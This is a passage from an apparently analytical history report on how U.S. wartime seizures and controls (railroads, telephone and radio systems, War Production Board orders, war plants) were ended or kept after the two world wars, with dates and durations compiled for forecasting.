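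Eleven weeks later Congress had reversed the default, so keeping the railroads would require a new law. Section 14 of the Federal Control Act limited federal control to the war and a reasonable time afterwards, up to 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty (U.S. Congress, 1918). The president could return all the railroads sooner if he thought it desirable. In section 16, Congress declared that the act was emergency legislation and implied nothing about future policy on ownership.

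### Three plans after the armistice

When the fighting stopped in November 1918, Wilson had no plan for the railroads. He admitted this in his annual message that December, and said only that it would be wrong to return them to the old conditions unchanged. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railroads, took no side between public and private ownership in its report to Congress. On December 13 the Atlanta Georgian (1918) ran the headline "U. S. rail ownership planned, Senate told." The headline doesn't establish what the administration intended, but it gave newspaper readers reason to think permanent government ownership was possible.

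McAdoo wanted to keep control until January 1924. He argued that five years would take the railroads out of the 1920 election, let the government plan and finance improvements, and test unified operation in peacetime. He also thought 21 months was too short to draw up and carry out a plan for the whole system. His proposal did not necessarily mean permanent government ownership. The subtitle of Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, a January 1919 interview, reports that he foresaw private ownership at the end of the five years. Hines later supported the extension.

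Business groups supported private ownership of the railroads, but they wanted new rules rather than a return to the railroad law of 1916. The National Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to return the railroads as soon as it could pass the necessary legislation, and within the existing time limit if possible. It also wanted the railroads merged into a limited number of strong competing systems and the companies' securities put under federal control.

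The railroad unions wanted the government to keep the lines for good. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed what became known as the Plumb Plan. According to the encyclopedia entry *Plumb Plan*, the government would buy the railroads at fair value, subject to court review. A public corporation representing the government, the managers and the employees would then run them and use the profits to pay off the bonds, lower rates and raise wages. Sims introduced the bill in August 1919, saying it would help lower the cost of living. The newspaper report *Propose Federal Ownership of Railroads* says that the four main railroad unions and the American Federation of Labor endorsed it.

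### How Congress decided

By then Wilson had already decided to give the railroads back. In May 1919 he cabled Congress from Paris that he would do so at the end of the year. He returned them two months late because Congress had not finished the law that was to accompany the return.

The House passed its bill on November 17, 1919, by 203 votes to 115. The Senate passed a different bill on December 20 by 46 to 30. Four days later Wilson proclaimed that he would return the railroads on March 1, 1920, which gave Congress a deadline. The House approved the final text on February 21 by 250 to 150, and the Senate on February 23 by 47 to 17. Wilson signed it on February 28. Some of the votes against the bill may have come from members who wanted public ownership, but the totals do not show how many.

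A forecaster following these events would have seen the expected date of return move several times:

| When | Proposal or decision | Date of return it implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 1918 | Administration's first bill | None, until Congress voted for one |
| March 1918 | Federal Control Act | Within 21 months of the proclaimed peace |
| Winter of 1918–19 | McAdoo's extension | January 1924 |
| May 1919 | Wilson's message | End of 1919 |
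| August 1919 | Plumb Plan | Never |
| December 1919 | Wilson's proclamation | March 1, 1920 |

The 21-month limit never came into play. The 1918 act let the president return the railroads whenever he wished, and Wilson had announced a date before Congress finished its work. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* is therefore only partly right that Congress had to change the terms of return because the Senate had not ratified a peace treaty. The missing treaty did remove the deadline. The United States did not proclaim a separate peace with Germany until November 1921, so on that reckoning the government could lawfully have kept the railroads until August 1923, only a few months short of the date McAdoo wanted.

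The law would have allowed government control to last much longer, so the reasons for the early return were mainly political. Dixon argues that McAdoo lost because the public was tired of wartime controls and would not accept five more years of them. He also criticizes McAdoo's plan because it would have kept paying each company a fixed sum however badly its line performed. Only people who favored permanent public ownership had much reason to accept those terms.

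The Plumb Plan had organized support, but the Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) objected that railroad workers would largely control their own pay while taxpayers covered the cost, and that the parties would fight over the railroads for jobs to give away. It also asked what the railroads' "actual value" would mean, since the government would have had to settle on a price before buying them. The Republicans, who had won both houses of Congress in November 1918, were unlikely to pass a union plan for public ownership.

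The form of the takeover also favored the owners, though this is an inference. The companies kept title to the lines, received rent and could pay their regular dividends. Returning the railroads took a proclamation and some temporary support, whereas keeping them would have meant buying them for billions. Dixon adds that the reaction against government operation produced almost unanimous support for stronger regulation, so people who distrusted the railroads could get much of what they wanted without the government buying them.

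### What stayed after March 1, 1920

Federal control ended on March 1, but the U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920) kept the government closely involved. No railroad could lower its rates before September without the Interstate Commerce Commission's approval. The government guaranteed the companies' income at about the wartime level for six months, which cost it $668 million for the large railroads that accepted. It also set aside $300 million for loans and had lent $226 million of that by August 1921.

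The Interstate Commerce Commission's wider powers lasted much longer. Congress had let it set maximum rates since 1906. Now the commission could also set minimum rates, control the companies' issues of stocks and bonds, and decide whether they could merge or build new lines. Congress also told it to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return, and to recover part of the earnings of any company that did much better.

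The seizure only partly explains these changes. A joint committee of Congress had begun studying railroad regulation in 1916, and Dixon writes that reformers had long advocated many of the changes without success. He thinks the war experience made them much easier to pass. A forecaster should therefore count the new powers as a lasting change that came with the return of the railroads, but one that might have happened without the seizure.

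The act also created the Railroad Labor Board to decide disputes over wages and working conditions. Three of its nine members represented the workers, three the companies and three the public. A wage decision needed five votes, including at least one from a public member. Congress replaced the board in 1926 under the Railway Labor Act.

The government kept one small operation, the barges and tugs it had acquired during the war, which Congress ordered the Secretary of War to keep running on the inland waterways. The act also preserved the president's power to seize the railroads in a future war.

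Settling the accounts took years. The companies claimed that the government had returned their track and cars in worse condition, and Davis expected the claims to reach $700 million to $800 million. The government wanted to measure upkeep by comparing spending, adjusted for prices, with prewar spending. The companies wanted to compare the physical work done, because they believed wartime labor had been less efficient. By July 1921 Davis had settled $226 million of claims for $68 million, which suggests that the companies had asked for more than they expected to get.

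The office of Director General continued for many years after the government returned the railroads to their owners. When Davis resigned, Coolidge (1925) appointed a successor in *Proclamation, December 14, 1925*. The Railroad Administration did not close until July 1, 1939, more than 19 years after the return.

### How the answer changes with the definition

The government returned the railroads 794 days (26 months) after taking them and 476 days (about 16 months) after the armistice. The 16 months is well above the median of about six months for the First World War seizures on Frankfurter's list. A forecast made during a war has two unknowns, how long the war will last and how long the government will keep control afterwards. The 26 months combines both, while the 16 months is evidence only about the second.

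| What "reversed" means | Railroads reversed? | When | Days from the taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government gave up possession | Yes | March 1, 1920 | 794 |
| The original owners got the business back | Yes | March 1, 1920 | 794 |
| The earlier rules returned | No | Not with the return | None |

By the definitions used here, the railroad takeover was reversed, but not fully. If the income guarantee counts as continued control, the takeover ended on September 1, 1920, after 978 days. Congress did not restore the rules of 1916 even in 1980, when it removed much of the regulation of railroad rates and created a new system.

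Counting companies would give a much faster answer, since the 2,161 short lines came out of federal control after only 183 days. But many of those lines were tiny, and Wilson's order had covered some that federal officials never actually ran. The four entries for the case are:

- Taken: December 28, 1917.
- Returned: March 1, 1920, except for the short lines released on June 29, 1918.
- To whom: the same companies, still owned by their stockholders.
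- What stayed: wider powers for the Interstate Commerce Commission; the Railroad Labor Board, until 1926; government barge lines; loans, and claims that took years to settle.

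## Telephones, telegraphs, cables and radio in two world wars

The government also took over communications in the First World War. The Navy controlled radio from April 1917, and the Post Office took over the telephone and telegraph lines at the end of July 1918. The Post Office returned the lines to the same companies exactly one year later. The Navy kept the radio stations for almost three years, and most of the long-distance stations then went to a company founded after the war began.

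### The resolution of July 1918

By 1913 the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). Albert Burleson, Wilson's Postmaster General, had argued since that year that the government should buy the telephone and telegraph systems. A bill for permanent government operation died in a House committee in early 1918. On June 27 its sponsor, James Aswell of Louisiana, introduced a new version that limited government operation to the duration of the war.

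The immediate worry was a strike by telegraph operators, who had threatened to walk out on July 8 at Western Union, the largest telegraph company. Their union called it off at the request of the Secretary of Labor. The House committee heard only Burleson and the secretaries of war and the Navy, who all wanted a permanent takeover and warned of spies and a paralyzed network. The House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4 after supporters produced a letter from Wilson endorsing it.

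Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if the telegraph operators struck. He signed the resolution on July 16, and six days later, although there was no strike, he proclaimed that the government would take the lines at midnight on July 31.

The time limit in the resolution was more reliable, though not very tight. Government control had to end when the president proclaimed that ratifications of the peace treaty had been exchanged. If that date is determined as it is for the railroads, the government could have kept the wires until November 1921.

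### A year under the Post Office

The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network. Burleson told the companies' officers and employees to stay in their jobs, and from January 1919 a board of industry executives directed operations. Burleson had expected Theodore Vail, the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), to care only about profits, but the two became friends and Burleson came to treat him as a confidential adviser.

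The contract that Burleson approved on October 5, 1918, was generous to AT&T. The government would maintain the usual dividend of $8 a share, pay the taxes, keep the property in repair and cover any losses. AT&T's long-distance business also kept collecting a 4.5 percent fee from the local Bell companies. Janson and Yoo point out that the company kept roughly its earlier rate of return while the government took the risk.

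Burleson then raised prices. On August 28 he let telephone companies charge $5 to $15 to install a telephone, something AT&T had long wanted, saying the fee would save scarce labor and materials. A week after the armistice he cut the fee to $3.50 and defended it as ordinary business practice. Long-distance rates rose by 20 percent in January 1919, and he approved higher local rates in March. The increases came to about $50 million.

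State regulators, who normally set local rates, won injunctions against some of the increases in ten states. On June 2, 1919, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Burleson in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, ruling that Congress's war power extended to rates within a state.

The system still lost money. The Treasury paid just over $13 million, including about $9 million to AT&T, which had waived another $4 million. That was tiny compared with the railroads' losses, and Congress could return the wires with a very short law.

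### Ocean cables, taken after the armistice

Wilson had left the ocean cables out of his July proclamation. He added them on November 2, 1918, but Burleson did not issue the order taking possession until November 18, a week after the fighting had stopped. Critics said the purpose was to extend government control permanently, since the military need had passed.

Burleson's own explanation partly supports them. He wanted a single national communications system and thought that competing cable companies wasted capacity. When Clarence Mackay, the head of the Commercial Cable Company, refused to combine his cables with Western Union's, Burleson handed the management of both to Western Union's president. In March 1919 he removed Mackay's officers and directors and put a member of his operating board in charge of the company. AT&T's managers had kept their jobs because they wanted much the same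 things as Burleson, but Mackay's case shows how quickly the government could tighten its control when a company's managers resisted.

### Why the wires came back so soon

Burleson tried to keep the wires under government control. In a statement of November 29, 1918, published as *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, he put the physical value of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and that of the other telephone companies at no more than $400 million. He thought the public objected mainly to the cost of buying them, and suggested that the government could keep paying the owners an annual rent instead. Renting had made the railroads easy to hand back, but it could also have let the government keep the wires without the expense of buying them.

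In December the chairman of the House post office committee proposed letting Burleson negotiate to buy telephone lines. By the end of January most of his committee wanted to return the lines at the end of 1919, and over the next few months government control lost nearly all its remaining supporters. Telephone operators struck across parts of New England in April, and Burleson told Wilson that giving in would be "a fatal mistake." Customers had expected lower rates because the government did not need a profit. Aswell said publicly that if government control meant higher rates, he apologized for his resolution.

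At hearings in May and June, AT&T, the independent telephone companies and state regulators all asked the government to return the lines. So did the head of an association of Western Union employees, who said his members, unlike the railroad workers, favored private control. His association was on good terms with the company, so he may not have spoken for the telegraph operators who struck that June. But no union campaign for public ownership comparable to the Plumb Plan delayed the return.

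Both houses passed the repeal on June 27, 1919. Wilson signed it on July 11, and government control ended at midnight on July 31, 262 days after the armistice and about seven months before it ended for the railroads. Congress let Burleson's rates continue for up to four months, which gave the companies time to apply to the state commissions.

### What AT&T kept

Janson and Yoo find several changes that outlasted government control. AT&T kept the installation charge, even though Burleson had introduced it as a war measure. It also kept a national schedule of long-distance rates based on average costs, so city callers helped pay for rural service. The Post Office already priced letters in a similar way, and by the 1920s state regulators commonly averaged telephone rates statewide.

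Their larger argument is that the takeover helped AT&T regain its monopoly. The company had promised the Justice Department in the 1913 Kingsbury Commitment that it would stop buying telephone companies that competed with it directly. Independent companies then had about 45 percent of the market. Burleson ordered competing local systems to continue with merger plans and approved 34 consolidations. The Bell System's purchases of telephone lines jumped in 1918 and fell again after the government gave up control. By 1934 it had 80 percent of the market.

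The takeover was only one of the causes, though the timing fits. AT&T's purchases had already picked up in 1917, when many independent companies wanted to sell and the Justice Department loosened its interpretation of the agreement. In 1921 Congress ended antitrust review of telephone mergers, with the independents' support. The installation charge and the uniform long-distance rates are easier to trace to the government's year in control.

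The seizure may have weakened federal power over telephone rates. Burleson's rate increases had angered the states, and the Communications Act of 1934 barred federal regulators from setting rates for calls within a state. Janson and Yoo think the memory of his tenure probably contributed to this limit, though they infer it from the contrast with the railroads, where federal power over local rates survived.

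The return of the wires counts as a full reversal under the definitions used here, because the same owners got their companies back and the government kept no new powers over them. Most of the lasting changes were ones AT&T had wanted.

### The Navy's radio stations

Wilson took control of radio on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war. He did not have to ask Congress because the Radio Act of 1912 already allowed it. The Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network and closed the rest, including every amateur station.

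The Navy bought many of the stations outright during the war, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), an official history. These included the coastal and Alaskan stations of the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, usually called American Marconi. Federal Telegraph, its largest rival owner of stations, also sold to the Navy. In December 1918 the Evening Post's *Marconi Wireless* (1918) reported that the Navy had bought all but four of American Marconi's stations. The Navy only leased the remaining long-distance stations, which belonged to American Marconi and the Tropical Radio Company.

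Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted the government to keep everything. Ten days after the armistice, a House committee chairman introduced a bill to give the Navy permanent control of radio, and Wilson supported it. The Navy had already offended the companies and the amateurs, and it was competing with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department for control. Members of Congress, angry that the Navy had bought radio companies during the war, shelved the bill and banned further purchases. A second attempt in July 1919 also failed.

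### A new American owner

By then the Navy's officers had another plan. General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, a generator powerful enough to send radio signals reliably across an ocean. American Marconi's British parent company offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, plus $1 million toward development, in return for exclusive use of the alternator. Britain already dominated the ocean cables, and the officers feared the sale would give it control of long-distance radio as well.

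In April 1919 Rear Admiral Bullard, the director of naval communications, and his colleague Hooper persuaded General Electric's directors to drop the sale. Bullard told one of them, Owen Young, that Wilson himself wanted an American-controlled radio company. Howeth believes this but found no record of the instructions Bullard received, and both Wilson and Bullard were dead by the time anybody looked into the question in 1929.

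General Electric had spent more than $1 million on a machine without a buyer. The officers suggested it set up a radio company and helped draft a charter in which the Navy promised to ask Congress for a monopoly. Daniels would not sign without consulting the cabinet and Congress, so General Electric went ahead without the government's formal approval.

General Electric still needed American Marconi's stations and patents. On September 5, 1919, American Marconi's British parent sold General Electric its 364,826 shares in the company. The parent's directors were reluctant to sell, but they thought Congress might outlaw foreign control of American stations. General Electric incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on October 17, and RCA took over American Marconi's business on November 20. American Marconi's other shareholders could exchange their stock for RCA's, and employees noticed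 little change except the new name on their paychecks.

RCA's articles of incorporation barred foreigners from serving as officers or directors and from voting more than 20 percent of the stock. At the board's invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at its meetings.

The Navy gave up the leased stations at midnight on February 29, 1920, the same night the railroads went back to their owners. Howeth writes that the officers' efforts had delayed the return until RCA could be formed. An account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, written from the government's side, also describes officials waiting for the Marconi deal before transferring the stations. Part of the Navy's 1,060 days of control was therefore spent finding an owner the government would accept.

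### Does a new owner count as a reversal?

For the leased stations, the answer depends on the definition:

- Possession ended on March 1, 1920, so the government had reversed the seizure.
- American Marconi did not get its business back. Its American shareholders could keep an interest through RCA stock, but its British parent had sold out.
- The earlier law applied again, because commercial stations went back to operating under the Radio Act of 1912. The new limits on foreign ownership were in RCA's own articles, not in a statute.

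This was only a partial reversal, because a different company received the business. The most important change is obvious from comparing who held the stations before and after, but not from the statutes alone.

The stations that the Navy bought are harder to classify as seizures, because American Marconi agreed to sell them. But the Navy already controlled them under a wartime order, which must have weakened the company's bargaining position. Howeth describes only the leased stations as being returned. If the purchases count as part of the seizure, most of American Marconi's stations became government property, although the few that returned to private hands were the most valuable for overseas traffic.

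RCA disappointed the Navy. Agreements with AT&T in 1920 and Westinghouse in 1921 gave it a very strong position in radio patents. For a time it refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival operators, or to shipowners who did not lease or buy its equipment or use its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young, and Congress later ordered a study of the industry. Meanwhile the Navy went on carrying commercial messages on routes that private companies did not serve, under a law that Congress extended to June 1925.

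| Property | Taken | Returned | Days | To whom | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and telegraph lines | July 31, 1918 | July 31, 1919 | 365 | The same companies | Installation charge; uniform long-distance rates; mergers of local systems |
| Ocean cables | Nov. 18, 1918 | ? (by July 31, 1919) | At most 255 | The same companies | Not recorded |
| Leased radio stations | April 6, 1917 | March 1, 1920 | 1,060 | RCA, in place of American Marconi; Tropical Radio | Limits on foreign ownership; a naval officer at RCA's board meetings |
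| Radio stations the Navy bought | April 6, 1917 | No return recorded | Open | The Navy kept them | Government ownership |

### Section 606 in the Second World War

When the United States entered the Second World War, the president already had power over radio and did not need a new resolution. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 gave him this power once he proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. He could suspend the rules for radio stations, close a station and remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it in return for compensation. Only the last of these counts as a seizure in this report. The section set no end date for any of these measures.

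The president had no such power over telephone and telegraph lines, because the resolution of 1918 had lapsed. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended extending section 606 to them. The committee argued that officials could not stop to negotiate with several thousand independent telephone companies in an emergency. Under its bill, the power over wires would end no later than six months after the war or threat of war, and Congress could end it sooner by resolution, without the president's approval. This limit was firmer than the one in 1918, which had depended on a peace treaty.

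The committee also wrote that no agency planned to take over communications in general. The committee wanted the president to be able to use particular lines at short notice. Roosevelt had given his radio powers to the Defense Communications Board, later renamed the Board of War Communications. Its five members came from the Federal Communications Commission, the Army, the Navy, the State Department and the Treasury.

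The committee's report is good evidence of what the government could do and intended to do in December 1941, but it was written too early to show how the board used its powers. Frankfurter's list offers some indirect support for the committee's assurance. None of the industry-wide seizures it records after 1941 involved telephones, telegraphs or radio, and the 1943 seizure of Western Electric's Baltimore plant arose from a strike. But Frankfurter relied mainly on labor records, so he could easily have missed a radio station that the Army or Navy used under section 606.

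A forecaster should therefore leave section 606 out of the return rate until they have dates for the common form from the board's individual orders. Counting the whole power as one reversed seizure would add a success without evidence that the government had taken anything. The forecaster should also count orders that closed a station separately from orders that put a department in charge of one, because the owner of a closed station may have lost the business without the government ever running the station.

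## What the United States gave up and what it kept after 1945

Plant seizures were a small part of the government's control over American industry in the Second World War. Officials also told private manufacturers what they could make and how much metal they could use, spent about $16 billion on new factories, and built an atomic bomb industry in secret. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the government lifted most of these controls on manufacturers within weeks. It took from a few months to almost ten years to sell the factories, and it kept some of them. It has never given up the nuclear weapons industry.

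None of this was seizure under the definitions used here, because the manufacturers kept possession of their plants, and the new factories and the bomb industry had no earlier owner. The record is still useful to a forecaster because the same government had to decide, after one war, which of its powers it could do without.

### How the War Production Board controlled industry

Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942. Its basic tool was the priority rating, which companies with military contracts put on their purchase orders. Suppliers had to accept rated orders and fill them before lower-rated or unrated ones. The Board also issued limitation orders, which restricted or banned products, and conservation orders, which restricted the use of scarce materials. Car makers built their last civilian car on February 10, 1942. The industry sold 139 cars in 1943, all from stock,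 according to Henderson's *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* (2010).

Ratings determined which companies got materials first, but officials could issue more top ratings than there was metal to fill, much as their predecessors had done with priority tags on railroad freight in 1917. The Board first tried having each producer apply to it directly for materials, but Time magazine reported in 1942 that the scheme had failed because of the paperwork it required. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a senior official at the Board, then designed the Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in part on April 1, 1943, and in full on July 1.

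Every quarter, the plan allotted steel, copper and aluminum to fourteen government agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of their allotments on to their suppliers. If the Maritime Commission gave a shipyard 10,000 tons of steel, for example, the yard could pass 500 tons to the company that made its winches, and that company could then order its steel from a mill. Every ton came out of some agency's allotment, so total orders could not exceed the supply as long as the Board had estimated it correctly.

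These powers were very broad, but the owners still ran their companies, kept the profits and could appeal against an order. Julius Krug, the Board's chairman, claimed in *War Production in 1944* (1945) that the Board used its powers as sparingly as the war allowed. One would expect its chairman to write that, but the appeals were real and the Board did drop orders during the war.

### How many orders there were

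Newspapers reported in August 1945 that the Board had scrapped all but about 40 of its 400 controls on industry. The number of controls must have peaked above 400, because the Board had begun lifting restrictions that spring.

The order numbers give a rough idea of how many orders the War Production Board issued during the war. The Civilian Production Administration's *Products Priorities* (1945) lists the orders still valid on December 1, 1945, with limitation orders numbered as high as 352 and conservation orders above 300. If the Board numbered them without many gaps, it issued more than 650 orders of these two kinds, though they were not all in force at once. Only about fifteen limitation orders remained in December.

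The remaining controls covered newsprint, antifreeze, mining equipment, glass containers, women's lingerie and men's work clothes, and conservation orders still applied to tin, lead, burlap, molasses and pigs' bristles. By then civilian producers could get a priority rating under only one regulation, which officials used to break bottlenecks in goods such as coal, lumber and the new antibiotic streptomycin.

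### Why relaxing the controls failed before August 1945

Officials had tried to loosen the controls before the war ended. In June 1944 Donald Nelson, then the Board's chairman, announced that its regional offices could let factories with spare workers and materials make civilian goods. The Army objected that this would draw workers away from war production. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization for Roosevelt, delayed the plan until August 15 and made each approval depend on the local labor supply. Military leaders demanded that Roosevelt remove Nelson, and Nelson left on a mission to China.

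The plan barely survived him. *Postlude to War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, records that it was almost inoperative by December 1944, when the Germans counterattacked in the Ardennes. The Army had a reasonable case, since monthly munitions production had never met its schedule. Krug also reported that cutbacks, and even the threat of them, had driven away workers whom war plants could not quickly replace.

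After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Board lifted its limits on about 73 types of products. Factories could order metal for civilian goods, but the war against Japan still took most of it, so few additional goods reached consumers before August.

Decontrol began more than a year after Nelson's announcement. Officials made several such announcements in 1944, but bad military news overturned them.

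### Decontrol after Japan's surrender

The government moved quickly after the war ended. The table shows the number of days from August 14, 1945, using dates from the official history and from Henderson.

| Control | Ended | Days after Japan's surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on changing jobs; gasoline and fuel oil rationing | August 16, 1945 | 2 |
| Controlled Materials Plan | By the end of August 1945 | At most 17 |
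| The War Production Board itself | November 3, 1945 | 81 |
| All rationing except sugar | By the end of 1945 | At most 139 |
| Price controls, except on rental housing, sugar and rice | November 9, 1946 | 452 |

Government contracts ended quickly too. The War Department canceled 70,848 of them in August 1945 alone. By the end of the year the government had canceled about 303,000 wartime contracts and settled all but 52,000, which included many of the hardest. After the First World War, claims over the condition of the railroads took years to settle.

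Preparation explains much of the difference. Wilson had no plan for the railroads when the fighting stopped in 1918. In the Second World War, the Board was studying how to end its controls by April 1943, and by July 1944 Congress had passed a law on settling canceled contracts. Most agencies had plans ready by the fall of 1944.

The people running the controls also had little reason to keep them. Krug believed that the Board's authority covered only war production and wanted it to close early. Many of its senior staff were businessmen with companies to go back to. Time reported that James Folger returned to his family's coffee business and Harold Boeschenstein to a glass-fiber company. The Board employed 22,000 people at its largest, but few were career officials whose future depended on it.

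Some officials and businesses wanted to keep the controls longer. The price control agency argued that production controls helped it hold prices down, and some businesses wanted the Board to go on securing scarce materials for them. *The Removal of War Production Board Controls on Business, 1944–1946* (Bernstein, 1965) describes disagreement among the agencies and indecision among businessmen. On September 6, Truman asked Congress to extend the Board's legal powers beyond December 31 so that officials could still control scarce goods such as tin and crude rubber (*Special Message to the Congress Presenting a 21-Point Program*, 1945). Congress extended some of those powers into 1947.

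Truman (1945), in *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*, moved the Board's functions to a new agency and kept its existing orders in force. About 60 orders remained, mostly in fields such as textiles and construction. The Board's closing date, November 3, is therefore slightly too early as an end date for those 60 orders and more than two months too late for most of the others.

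Price controls lasted longest because shortages outlasted the war. They lapsed on June 30, 1946, after Truman vetoed a bill he considered too weak, and food prices rose by almost 13 percent in a month. He signed a new law restoring them on July 25, but a meat shortage followed, and he gave up most of the remaining controls four days after his party lost Congress in November. Price controls had taken fifteen months to end. Henderson, who argues that quick deregulation produced the postwar boom, writes that the government ended its controls "almost as quickly as it had started them," which is true of the Controlled Materials Plan but not of price controls.

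### What returned with the Korean War

The production controls came back five years later. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and that September Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which is still in force. A new National Production Authority brought back the Controlled Materials Plan on July 1, 1951, less than six years after the Board abolished the original.

The second, lighter version reserved steel, copper and aluminum for defense production, and Time reported that civilian producers would compete for the rest. The government ended this plan in mid-1953 but kept a smaller permanent system that gives defense orders priority.

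The government removed most production controls within three weeks of the end of the war, but American manufacturers were under such controls again within ten years. Officials still knew how to run them, and in 1951 they even reused the name.

### Factories the government paid for

Private companies were reluctant to build war plants they might not need afterwards, so the government paid for many of them. The Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the federal lending agency the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, built or bought plants and leased them to companies to run. By the end of the war it owned 10 to 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity, according to American Affairs. Its share was 96 percent in synthetic rubber, 90 percent in magnesium, 71 percent in aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58 percent in aluminum smelting and refining. It owned about 1,000 plants that had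 cost some $6.8 billion. The Army and Navy owned many others.

Possession was rarely a problem, because a private company was usually already running the plant. The question was whether that company or another would buy it. Hans Klagsbrunn, the corporation's counsel, told a Senate committee that plants could not easily be put up for sale during the war because the military might suddenly need one again. Time reported that several plants that had been surplus a month earlier were already going back into war production.

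In October 1944 the U.S. Congress passed the Surplus Property Act, which required agencies to get as nearly as possible the fair value of what they sold. But it also gave priority to federal agencies, then to state and local governments and nonprofit institutions, then to veterans, farmers and small businesses. The Attorney General had to approve the sale of any plant worth more than $10 million. Leases on plants that had cost more than $5 million could run for no more than five years, which gave lessees little time to earn back the cost of converting them.

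Congress also put three people in charge of the sales, and their disagreements delayed decisions until Congress replaced them with a single administrator in July 1945. By the end of that year, agencies had declared $12.9 billion of property surplus and sold $2.9 billion of it. Those totals include everything from aircraft to blankets, so they are weak evidence about factories, but they show that selling property was much slower than revoking an order.

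### Steel and aluminum plants

Some plants had only one likely buyer. Time reported that Bethlehem Steel bought the blast furnaces and coke ovens the government had built on its land for $22 million, the cost of building them. A U.S. Steel subsidiary paid $65 million for government steel facilities that fitted into U.S. Steel's works at Homestead, Duquesne and Braddock in Pennsylvania, and no other company could have used them, according to Time.

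The Geneva steel works in Utah, which had cost about $200 million, was a complete plant, so it could have gone to a rival. Time reported that U.S. Steel, which had built and run the plant for the government, at first refused to lease or buy it, and that the company's president gave the five-year lease limit as the main reason. When the government opened bids on May 1, 1946, U.S. Steel had made the best of six offers. It bid $40 million for the plant, about a fifth of what the plant had cost, and $7.5 million for inventories, and it promised to spend at least $18.6 million on converting the plant. The Attorney General cleared the sale in June, and the company took over two days later, ten months after Japan's surrender.

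The government chose new owners for its aluminum plants. The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) had been the only American producer of new aluminum before the war, and during the war it built and ran most of the government's plants. By December 1943 the country was already making more aluminum than it needed, and officials closed four smelting lines. In March 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, and selling it the plants would have made that monopoly larger.

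In 1946 the government transferred most of the plants to Reynolds Metals and to one of the industrialist Henry Kaiser's companies, at first largely through leases. Alcoa also agreed to let others use its ore-refining patents. By 1950 Alcoa had only about half of the country's capacity to make new aluminum. The plants were in private hands within about a year of the war's end, but the industry had changed more than it would have if the government had sold them to their wartime operator.

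Government ownership therefore gave officials a chance to reshape a market, as the Navy's control of radio stations had helped it create RCA in 1919. The 1944 law made such reshaping an open policy. For the companies, the new shape of the market could matter more than whether the government left in six months or twelve.

### Synthetic rubber and the plants that stayed public

The government took much longer to give up its synthetic rubber plants. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia had cut off most of the country's natural rubber, so the government built a new industry and had tire and chemical companies run the plants. Natural rubber became available again after the war, but officials wanted to keep an alternative in case of another war, so they kept some plants running and closed others without selling them.

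The Korean War seemed to prove them right. In January 1950, government plants were making general-purpose synthetic rubber at a rate of 217,000 tons a year. After the invasion that June, the government reopened all the idle plants, according to a January 1952 presidential message (Truman Library, 1952). The reopening also delayed any sale, since the government was unlikely to sell plants it was bringing back into use.

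In the spring of 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a plan to sell 28 synthetic rubber plants. Time expected the industry to be in private hands within a year. Congress passed the necessary law on August 7, 1953, with the stated aim of a "free, competitive, synthetic rubber industry" (U.S. Code, 2014). A special commission then had to negotiate each sale and get it past Congress. In the spring of 1955 it sold the six largest plants and had contracts ready for 20 more, which left one small plant in West Virginia without a bidder, Time reported. The 27 plants had cost $500 million and by then had a book value of $160 million.

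The government sold the plants almost ten years after the end of the war it had built them for, and two years after a president had approved the plan. It kept a claim on them through a national-security clause in the contracts, meant to ensure the plants would be available in an emergency. In 1956, Eisenhower assigned officials to administer the clause (American Presidency Project, *Executive Order 10678*).

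Other plants never went on sale. Congress transferred alcohol plants in Muscatine, Iowa; Kansas City, Missouri; and Omaha, Nebraska, to the Department of Agriculture without payment (*7 USC 439*). The Army kept much of its ammunition industry. It still owns the Lake City plant in Missouri, the Radford plant in Virginia and the Holston plant in Tennessee, all of which date from the early 1940s, and private companies operate them.

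The government also kept some aircraft plants. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists the bomber plant that Bell Aircraft ran at Marietta, Georgia, in 1944 as a government-owned, company-operated factory. The plant closed after the war, and the Air Force reopened it under Lockheed in 1951. At Fort Worth, Texas, Lockheed Martin now builds fighters in a government-owned plant that dates from 1942.

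These plants all made products that the military kept buying and that had little or no civilian market. A steel mill could make rails or car bodies after the war, but only the military needed a plant that could make artillery propellant by the ton. A count of sales will miss these plants, because the government could keep them without deciding anything.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Atomic Energy Commission

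The atomic bomb industry began in 1942 as an Army program, the Manhattan Project. It spent about $2 billion building uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Companies and universities, including DuPont, Union Carbide and the University of California, did most of the work under contract, but they didn't own the plants or the bomb material, and wartime secrecy kept them from selling what they learned.

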